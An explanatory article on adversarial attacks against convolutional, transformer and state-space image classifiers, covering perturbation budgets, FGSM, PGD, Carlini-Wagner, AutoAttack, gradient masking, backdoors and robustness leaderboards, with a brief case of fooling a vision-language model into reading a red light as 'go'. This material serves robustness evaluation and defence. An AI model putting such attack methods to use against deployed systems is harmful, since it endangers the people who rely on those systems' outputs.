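# Adversarial attacks on convolutional and transformer vision models, and what they leave open for mixed architectures

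## Adversarial examples and the networks they were found in

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a computer vision model misclassifies it, while a person still sees the original content. The usual target is an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that changes too faint to notice could make a leading classifier of the time label unrelated photographs "ostrich". That classifier was a convolutional network, the type that dominated computer vision until about 2020. Vision transformers have since become its main rival, and networks built from state-space layers arrived in 2024. Researchers have found adversarial examples in all three types but have mostly studied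 the types separately, so it is unclear how much of what they learned applies to a network, or a system of networks, that combines several.

### The definition and the budget

Write an image x as a list of d numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so d is 150,528. A classifier f turns x into one score for each of K classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it predicts the true class, y. *Square Attack* (2019), which presents an attack that works without the model's gradients, gives the standard conditions for a second image x̂ to be an adversarial example for x:

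arg maxₖ fₖ(x̂) ≠ y,  ‖x̂ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,  x̂ ∈ [0,1]ᵈ

In words, the classifier gets x̂ wrong, x̂ lies within a distance ε of x, and x̂ is still a valid picture, with no value below black or above full brightness. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the subscript p specifies the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

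Most work on image classifiers uses ℓ∞. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why the budgets come as fractions of 255:

| ℓ∞ budget | Largest change to one value | Share of the full range | Where a value of 120 can end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4 levels | 1.6% | 116 to 124 |
| 8/255 | 8 levels | 3.1% | 112 to 128 |
| 16/255 | 16 levels | 6.3% | 104 to 136 |

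The cap applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change all 150,528 values by the full amount at once. Limits set under different norms therefore can't be compared directly. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. Changing a single red value from zero to full brightness gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1, but that change is almost 64 times the 4/255 cap.

The customary budget also varies with the dataset and the research community. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives 8/255 as typical for CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs) and 0.3, or about 76/255, for MNIST (handwritten digits). Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use 16/255, following common practice in their specialty. Every image inside the 4/255 budget also lies inside the 16/255 budget, so a classifier's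 worst-case accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, and a result at one budget does not establish the result at another.

Researchers report results as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a given attack and budget, or as attack success rate, the share of attacked images that it misclassifies. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 500 of those. Robust accuracy is then 30%. The success rate is 62.5% if the attacker used only the 800 correctly labeled images, but 70% if the attacker used all 1,000 and counted the 200 original errors as successes. *SoK* (2023), a critical review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, notes that definitions of success also vary, with some authors comparing against the true label and others against the model's original prediction. Measured robust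 accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack may succeed where the given one failed.

### Noise, corruption, poisoning and backdoors

Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes of similar size. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on a small network with two hidden layers that classified MNIST digits. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every image. Gaussian noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Even with noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was 51%. They suggested that adversarial examples sit in small pockets of the space of possible images, which random sampling around a picture will almost never hit but an optimiser finds easily. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent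 Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack.

Fog, blur, snow and compression are another matter again. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set called ImageNet-C from 15 such corruptions at five severities each. They define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions c that occur in the world, and contrast it with the worst case that an attacker looks for:

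corruption robustness = 𝔼꜀[ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]
adversarial robustness = min over ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

δ is the perturbation and b is a small limit on its size. Read literally, the second line uses one δ for all images. In practice, an attacker computes a new δ for each image, which is worse for the classifier. A network can have either property without the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against adversarial examples, which attackers had already broken, still made predictions much steadier under common perturbations.

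An adversarial example leaves the model unchanged, whereas in a poisoning attack, the attacker puts altered examples into the training data so that the finished model is faulty. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the fault stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. In *BadNets* (2017), the researchers added small trigger images to stop signs in the training set and labeled them "speed limit". They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples by the trigger, which works on any input to any model poisoned with it, whereas an attacker usually fits an adversarial perturbation to one image. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020)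 distinguishes them by timing, since the maker of an adversarial example can reach the model only after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies adversarial examples as "evasion" and lists targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks.

### What the attacker knows and wants

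A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides them into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The budget ε describes the attacker's capabilities.

A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel value to raise the error fastest. A black-box attacker has no such access. Some black-box attackers can query the target and get back either its scores for all classes or just the final label. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that each query takes time and money, so these attackers also try to limit the number of queries. Others compute a perturbation on their own surrogate model without querying the target, and rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made on one model to work on another.

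An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attacker has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attacker has one. Targeted attacks also take much more effort. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows them 300 optimisation steps, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks.

Few real attackers fit the ℓ∞ threat model exactly. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* notes that they rarely control every pixel of an image, and that many would rather print a conspicuous patch and stick it on an object. The ℓ∞ budget is best understood as a controlled test of the model. The underlying method still carries over to current systems. In NVIDIA's demonstration, 20 optimisation steps on an image of a red traffic light changed the answer of PaliGemma 2, a model that takes both images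 and text, from "stop" to "go".

### How each kind of network moves information across an image

An image classifier has to combine evidence from many parts of a picture to label it. Types of network differ in the layers that combine this evidence and in how a small change to one part of the picture reaches the final scores.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, a 3×3 filter multiplies the nine values beneath it by its nine weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same at every position and do not depend on the image. A unit in the first layer responds to a 3×3 area, one in the second layer to 5×5, and one in layer n to a square 2n + 1 pixels wide, called its receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the area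 with real influence is much smaller. Pixels near the centre reach the unit by more paths than those near the edge, so influence falls away from the centre like a bell curve. For n layers of k×k filters with equal weights, the standard deviation of that curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With 24 layers of 3×3 filters, the receptive field is 49 pixels wide but the standard deviation is 4, so about 95% of the influence along each axis lies within 8 pixels of the centre. With 96 layers, the receptive field is 193 pixels wide but the standard deviation is only 8. Real networks spread information faster because they also shrink the image between stages, but they still combine nearby information before distant information.

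**Attention.** *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. It cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for a 224-pixel image. A linear map turns each patch into a vector called a token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. A self-attention layer computes a weight for every pair of tokens from their contents, then uses these weights to update each token with a weighted sum over the whole image. Several such computations, called heads, run side by side. One corner of the image can therefore affect the opposite corner in the first layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how far the heads reach. In the lowest layers some heads drew on nearby patches and some on distant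 ones, and in the highest layers every head was global. Convolutional networks have a built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, which a ViT has to learn. When Raghu and colleagues trained large ViTs only on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million photographs, the early layers never learned to attend locally.

A convolutional filter stays the same regardless of the input, but a transformer computes its attention weights from the image. By perturbing a patch, an attacker can therefore change both its content and how heavily the transformer weights it when processing the rest of the image.

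**State-space layers.** A state-space layer processes tokens in sequence and carries a fixed-size memory, the hidden state h, from one to the next:

hₜ = Ā hₜ₋₁ + B̄ xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the current token, yₜ is the output, and Ā, B̄ and C are matrices. Substituting the first equation into itself shows that a token s steps back contributes C Āˢ B̄ xₜ₋ₛ to the output. In a stable layer, each of the s multiplications by Ā tends to weaken that token's influence. Mamba, the design behind most recent vision models of this type, computes B̄, C and the step size that sets Ā from the current token, so the layer can keep some inputs and discard others.

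State-space layers are appealing because they need fewer operations than self-attention. In *Vision Mamba*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2024) count 4MD² + 2M²D operations for self-attention over M tokens of width D, and 8MDN for their state-space layer, where N is 16. For their smallest model (D = 192), the state-space layer needs about 9 times fewer operations at 196 tokens, and about 100 times fewer at the 6,084 tokens of a 1,248-pixel image. They measured a smaller speed-up, 2.8 times, for that large image.

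An image has no natural reading order, so the model's designers have to choose one. Zhu and colleagues scan the patches forwards and backwards. *VMamba* (2024) scans along rows and columns in both directions and merges the four results. On a 14 by 14 grid, a patch and the one directly below it are 14 steps apart in a row-by-row scan but adjacent in a column scan. *2DMamba* (2024) gives the example of a 3×3 grid. When the grid is flattened into a line, the top-left patch reaches the bottom-right one through Ā⁸, but a scan that respects both dimensions needs only Ā⁴. If each step kept 90% of the signal, 43% would remain after the flattened scan and 66% after the two-dimensional one. *Can Visual Mamba Improve AI-Generated Image Detection?* (2026) describes visual Mamba models as sensitive to patch order and scan direction, and *Partial Ring Scan* (2026) explains that rotating an image changes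 which tokens are adjacent on a fixed path.

There is reason to expect convolutional, transformer and state-space networks to fail differently. In a convolutional network, a local change stays local for many layers. In a transformer it can spread at once, and in a state-space network its reach should depend on where it falls along the scan. But such predictions are easy to get wrong. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) deleted a growing share of the pixels along the scanning direction, which might be expected to hurt VMamba, a state-space network. VMamba held up better than the transformers did, as did ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The three types also have a good deal in common. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) describes VMamba's block as an ordinary transformer block with the scanning module in place of self-attention.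 All three types are differentiable, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through any of them.

### Why the research went one type at a time

In their 2013 experiments, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest ℓ2 change r to an image x that made the classifier output a chosen wrong label l, without a fixed perturbation budget but keeping x + r a valid image. On AlexNet, a convolutional network, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two levels out of 255. They also reported that examples made for one network often fooled others with different settings or different training data. Their tables for this finding covered only small non-convolutional networks on MNIST, and error rates on the other model ranged from 2% to 87%. For convolutional networks, they had only early impressions that the same might hold.

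A year later *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) attributed the weakness to how linear these networks are, and reported that standard remedies against overfitting, such as dropout, did not reduce it much. For the rest of the decade, research on image classifiers was in effect research on convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues still called convolutional architectures dominant in 2020, but their largest ViT, pre-trained on some 300 million images, reached 88.55% on ImageNet and matched the best convolutional result. By the following summer Raghu and colleagues already cited several studies of ViT robustness. State-space models followed the same sequence. *Vision Mamba* and *VMamba* appeared in January 2024, and that June Malik and colleagues justified their study by the lack of any comparable work on the new type. Each new design first had to become accurate enough to be worth attacking,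 and researchers then ran the existing attacks on it with the older types as baselines.

Researchers also have a scientific reason to study networks of a single type. To attribute a network's robustness or vulnerability to attention, they need one whose layers mix spatial information by attention alone, whereas a hybrid network mixes it in two or more ways. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues accordingly compares four convolutional networks with four vision transformers. Theoretical work often covers only one family too, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

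The original ViT paper by Dosovitskiy and colleagues already tested a hybrid, which fed the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. Malik and colleagues tested another, MambaVision, which combines Mamba with attention. When they blanked a random 90% of each image's 16×16 patches, accuracy fell to 2% for the tiny version of MambaVision, compared with 35% for the tiny VMamba and 47% for the tiny Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. Blanking patches is not an adversarial attack, and the three models differ in more than their mixing layers, but the hybrid did worse than both of the others, which suggests that a hybrid's behaviour can't be safely guessed from its parts.

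## How attacks are computed and how a robustness claim is tested

Nearly every white-box attack on an image classifier is gradient ascent on the pixels. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the correct answer. The attacker then computes how the loss changes with each pixel and changes the pixels to raise it. Training does the reverse, holding the images fixed and changing the weights to lower the loss. Researchers run the same few attacks on convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids, so if an attack works badly on one type, that type looks more robust than it is.

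### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Take the simplest classifier, a linear one, whose score is the sum of every pixel value times a fixed weight, s = w·x. An attacker who adds η to the image changes the score by

w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each term wᵢηᵢ can be at most ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker reaches by giving ηᵢ the same sign as wᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε·sign(w). It raises the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the cap on each pixel does not depend on n but the total effect grows with n, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output.

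A 224-pixel colour image has n = 150,528 input values. With an average absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 4/255, the score moves by 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 2.36. If s is the gap between the scores of two classes, a shift of 2.36 changes the odds between them tenfold under the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities.

If each pixel value moves by the same 4/255, but up or down at random, the terms mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and its standard deviation is εm√n, or about 0.006 if all the weights have the same size. A shift of that size changes the odds by less than 1%. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can produce a shift √n, or 388, times as large as that standard deviation. This is why the noise that Szegedy and colleagues added to MNIST digits did so little harm.

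A deep network is not linear, but near a given image its loss J behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the entries of the gradient:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ

Putting the gradient in the place of w gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x̂ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the true label. The attack takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. For a linear two-class model, it finds the exact worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow et al. tested FGSM at ε = 0.25 on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The same attack made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

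They took these successes as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Later evidence contradicts the strong form of that claim. Networks built from the usual ReLU units are piecewise linear, so it is possible to count the pieces that a straight line through image space crosses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different pieces, and that the line between them crosses many more boundaries than a line in a random direction. FGSM works even though the assumption behind it is false as stated. But the gradient computed at the original image becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows toward the limit of the budget, so an attacker does better to recompute it along the way.

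### Many steps, and the smallest distance

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does that. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the standard version, which they credit to Madry and colleagues. The attacker starts from a random point x₀ within the budget around x and repeats

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α·sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

where L is the loss, α is a step size smaller than ε, and Proj pulls any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. Say a pixel has the value 120 on the scale of 0 to 255, the budget is 8 levels, the step is 2 and the random start puts the pixel at 125. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the sign then flips, the pixel goes back to 126. The attacker runs tens or hundreds of such steps, often from several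 random starts, because a run can get stuck.

PGD settles whether it can find an adversarial example within a given ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the nearest adversarial example, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. Requiring the classifier to output a chosen label t makes a hard constraint, so they replaced it with a penalty. In the notation of the software manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the ℓ2 version minimises

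‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·ℓ(x′),  ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′) + κ, 0 )

Z holds the logits, the network's raw scores before softmax. Suppose "cat" scores 6.0, "dog" scores 4.5, the target is "dog" and κ is zero. The penalty ℓ is then 1.5, and it falls to zero once the two scores are equal. From then on only the distance term matters, so the optimiser shrinks the perturbation instead of making the classifier more certain of "dog". A positive κ requires the target to lead the other classes by a margin. The constant c balances the penalty against the distance term. If c is too small, the image barely changes and the classifier still gets it right, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The attacker uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. To keep every pixel valid, the attacker writes the image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises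 w, as *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) describes.

Finding the smallest adversarial distance for each image is more informative than checking whether an attack succeeds at one ε, because the robust accuracy at any ε is then the fraction of images whose distance exceeds ε. Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on 100% of images with or without it.

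### AutoAttack

A better attack broke defensive distillation, but most researchers who test a new defence do not write a new attack for it. They run PGD, and its result depends on settings they choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to remove those choices.

The step size is the hardest setting to get right. A fixed step is either too large at the end of a run or too small at the beginning, and Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps, so a high step count is weak evidence of a strong attack. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range at once, and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-step run fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last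 checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled while the step size stayed the same, the algorithm halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. With the usual loss, it beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 defended models.

That usual loss, cross-entropy, has a flaw of its own. Its gradient is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where z are the logits and p the probabilities. Suppose the true class leads its only serious rival by 2 in the logits, which leaves the rival a probability of about 12%. Multiply all the logits by 100, and the classifier still makes exactly the same decisions. But the rival's probability is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. Every term of the gradient vanishes, PGD has no direction to follow, and the model appears robust. Croce and Hein avoid this with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

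DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 for logits 5, 3 and 1, and also −0.5 for logits 500, 300 and 100. It is positive only when the classifier misclassifies the image.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify. The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The second is Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The third is FAB, a minimal-distance attack that uses the gradients of the logits to find the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square regions of the image at random, keeps the changes that raise the loss, and stops after 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein chose attacks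 that fail in different circumstances, and in their results, given as percent robust accuracy, each attack fails in at least one case. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 or 0.031 (just under 8/255) for CIFAR-10.

| Defence and dataset | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
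| Adversarial training, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Level-set training, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Replacement for the softmax loss, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Cross-entropy attacks barely reduce the accuracy of the level-set model and the model with the replaced loss, and FAB has no effect on k-winners-take-all. Square Attack is the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks against adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but the strongest on MNIST. For all but one of 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 of them the gap was more than 10 points.

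### Why every robust accuracy is an upper bound

An adversarial example proves that the classifier can be made to fail on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust there. Adding attacks to an evaluation can therefore only lower the measured robust accuracy towards the true value or leave it unchanged. Computing the true value exactly is NP-hard even for tiny networks (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., *RobustBench*, 2020), so it is impractical for large ones.

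A certified method gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for certain images, that no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. For one MNIST model trained with such proofs in mind, the proven lower bound is 93.32% and AutoAttack's upper bound is 93.96%, so the true value is known to within two thirds of a point. On CIFAR-10 the same training method gives bounds of 32.24% and 32.64%, but the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For the more accurate networks that researchers want to compare, there is usually an upper bound but no useful lower bound.

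Testing on a limited number of images also adds sampling error. AutoAttack results for ImageNet often use 1,000 images. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 27.6% for one ImageNet model at 4/255. At that accuracy, the standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.4 points, so two networks one point apart cannot be distinguished on separate samples of that size.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple way to make a worthless defence look strong, which is to round an undefended network's final scores very finely. The scores then change only in tiny steps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM and PGD have no slope to follow. But the classifier's decisions and its adversarial examples hardly change, and an attacker can still find the slope by comparing the scores at nearby points.

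Gradient masking removes useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, reducing several to 0% accuracy.

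"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways a defence can make gradients less useful to an attacker, and gives a remedy for each. Some defences contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as a step that cleans the image before classification. The attacker runs that step as usual in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the cleaned image is close to the original, the approximation can return its input unchanged. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Other defences add randomness, so the gradient varies from run to run, and the attacker averages it over many runs. Defences that run the image through a long loop of computation can make gradients explode or vanish, and there the attacker changes variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

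Real robustness and masking can produce the same number in a results table. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms that give masking away, because none of them should occur when an attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- With an unlimited budget, the attack still does not bring accuracy to zero.
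- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues believe that adversarial training, which fits the network to adversarial examples as it learns, does not mask gradients. In the AutoAttack results above, the three gradient attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network agree to within half a point, while the results of the four attacks on k-winners-take-all range from 20% to 79%. The adversarially trained MNIST network, however, shows the second symptom mildly. Square Attack lowered its accuracy two points more than the best white-box attack did, which suggests that the gradient attacks fall somewhat short there. Close agreement between attacks that work on different principles is good evidence that the remaining images are hard to attack, but not proof, since all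 four attacks could miss the same adversarial examples.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new defences reported trying adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had been evaluated this way, and circumvented all of them using only well-known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one.

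One of the thirteen defences was a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift too much. The original paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8/255. The attacks tested there produce recognisable images. PGD produces images that the classifier labels with abnormal confidence, and the Carlini–Wagner attack produces images right at a decision boundary, where noise easily pushes them back across. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimised each image, averaging over the noise, until its full set of logits matched that of an ordinary photograph from another class. The classifier mislabelled every image and the detector rejected none. More steps of standard PGD would not have helped, because it was maximising the wrong quantity.

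"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences the paper covered. This is consistent with using AutoAttack, which is automatic by design, because Croce and Hein propose it only as a minimal test for new defences. A low AutoAttack score is enough to reject a robustness claim. A high score shows that the claim has survived well-known attacks, which is weaker evidence when the model is unusual.

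### RobustBench and its overestimated entries

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its common test, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its rules exclude some unusual models, since entries must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, give the same output every time for the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules mostly make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test for them is reliable. They acknowledge that the rules bias what the leaderboard covers.

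The organisers also accept stronger attacks from others and report each model's AutoAttack result alongside its lowest known result. If the two differ, AutoAttack overestimated the model's robustness.

| RobustBench entry, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known | Best known for the network it modifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |
| Neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
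| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |

K-winners-take-all is a defence that replaces a network's activation function with one that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly. Its designers intended this, because it makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Square Attack, which doesn't need the gradient, was much more successful than the white-box attacks, and restarting it 30 times instead of once lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked two other networks with the same activation by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, or two million gradients per image. This reduced the robust accuracy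 of an adversarially trained network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives much higher robust accuracy than that, so adding the defence made the network less robust.

The neural ODE entry adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The block sits on top of an existing adversarially trained WideResNet, a convolutional network. Under AutoAttack, it seems to raise the network's accuracy by almost five points from 66.58%. But when attackers computed perturbations on the WideResNet alone and transferred them to the combined model, they reduced its accuracy to 64.20%, less than the WideResNet's accuracy without the block.

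MeanSparse replaces values close to the average in a trained network's internal features with the average, which leaves flat stretches with no gradient. When BPDA substitutes an approximate gradient there, both versions of Auto-PGD cut measured robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, again slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%. This removes the evidence that MeanSparse helped, but a gap of 0.6 points between two upper bounds does not show that it does harm, particularly as the two networks faced different attacks.

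After the k-winners-take-all case, the organisers added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks. The leaderboard marks the k-winners-take-all and neural ODE entries as potentially unreliable but not the MeanSparse ones, so the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that a robustness estimate is reliable.

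These cases matter for mixed architectures because in each one the designers put an unfamiliar component into a convolutional network, and the standard test overestimated the network's robustness. The standard test was also developed on convolutional networks. When Croce and colleagues described the leaderboard's downloadable models, all of them were variants of two residual convolutional designs. Attention and state-space layers are differentiable and were not designed to mask gradients, so there is no particular reason to expect failures as bad as k-winners-take-all. Still, the attack that exposed the neural ODE block, transferring perturbations from the part of the model that is easy to attack, takes little compute and would suit any hybrid whose convolutional part can work as a classifier alone.

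### Cheaper tests, and one without attacks

AutoAttack is slow, and Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, measured what each part contributes on four defended CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images for each. On a WideResNet, the two Auto-PGD attacks reached a success rate of 32.2% after about 1,440 forward and backward passes per image. Adding FAB and Square Attack increased the number of passes to about 6,680 and left the rate at 32.2%. The result was similar on a second convolutional network and on XCiT, a vision transformer, where the rate went from 41.8% to 41.9%. On a network with k-winners-take-all, however, Square Attack raised the rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

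The study recommends the two Auto-PGD attacks for ordinary models and all four of AutoAttack's attacks when gradient masking is suspected. But evaluators also use Square Attack to detect signs of masking, and dropping it disables RobustBench's warning. Running Square Attack on a sample of the images would be a reasonable compromise. The study covers only one transformer and no hybrids, so the saving in computation is not yet established for either type of model.

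Most of the remaining computing time goes to the targeted Auto-PGD attack, which repeats its run for each target class. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) presents an untargeted attack that comes close to its strength in one run. The simplest version uses cross-entropy for the first gradient and DLR from then on. The better version also spends its first few steps pushing the image away from its tenth most likely class, until the choice of that class stabilizes. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, it left a robust accuracy of 67.44% in 275 seconds, against 67.29% in 1,938 seconds for the targeted attack. Over twelve combinations of network, dataset and norm, it fell short of the targeted attack by at most 0.7 points, on a dataset of house numbers. All the networks were wide residual networks. The method is faster in ordinary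 cases, but it still depends on a useful gradient, so it doesn't help with gradient masking.

Another proposal, *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), compares models' robustness without running attacks. It builds on the observation that a robust model's gradient tends to follow the visible structure of the picture, while a weak model's gradient looks scattered. The method computes one gradient for each of ten unlabelled public images, reduces it to its signs, and measures how closely its edges match those of the image. A higher score should mean a more robust model. Ranking fourteen classifiers took 18 seconds, whereas AutoAttack needed 5.4 hours for one large model on 1,000 images.

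Across four groups of models and two sources of images, the score put 83.72% of model pairs in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack did, compared with 50% for guessing. PGD and AutoAttack agreed on 96.7% of pairs in the one group where the researchers had results for both. The score is good enough for deciding which of many candidate models to attack first, which is the main use Wang, Luo and colleagues propose. They say it does not replace attacks or guarantee security.

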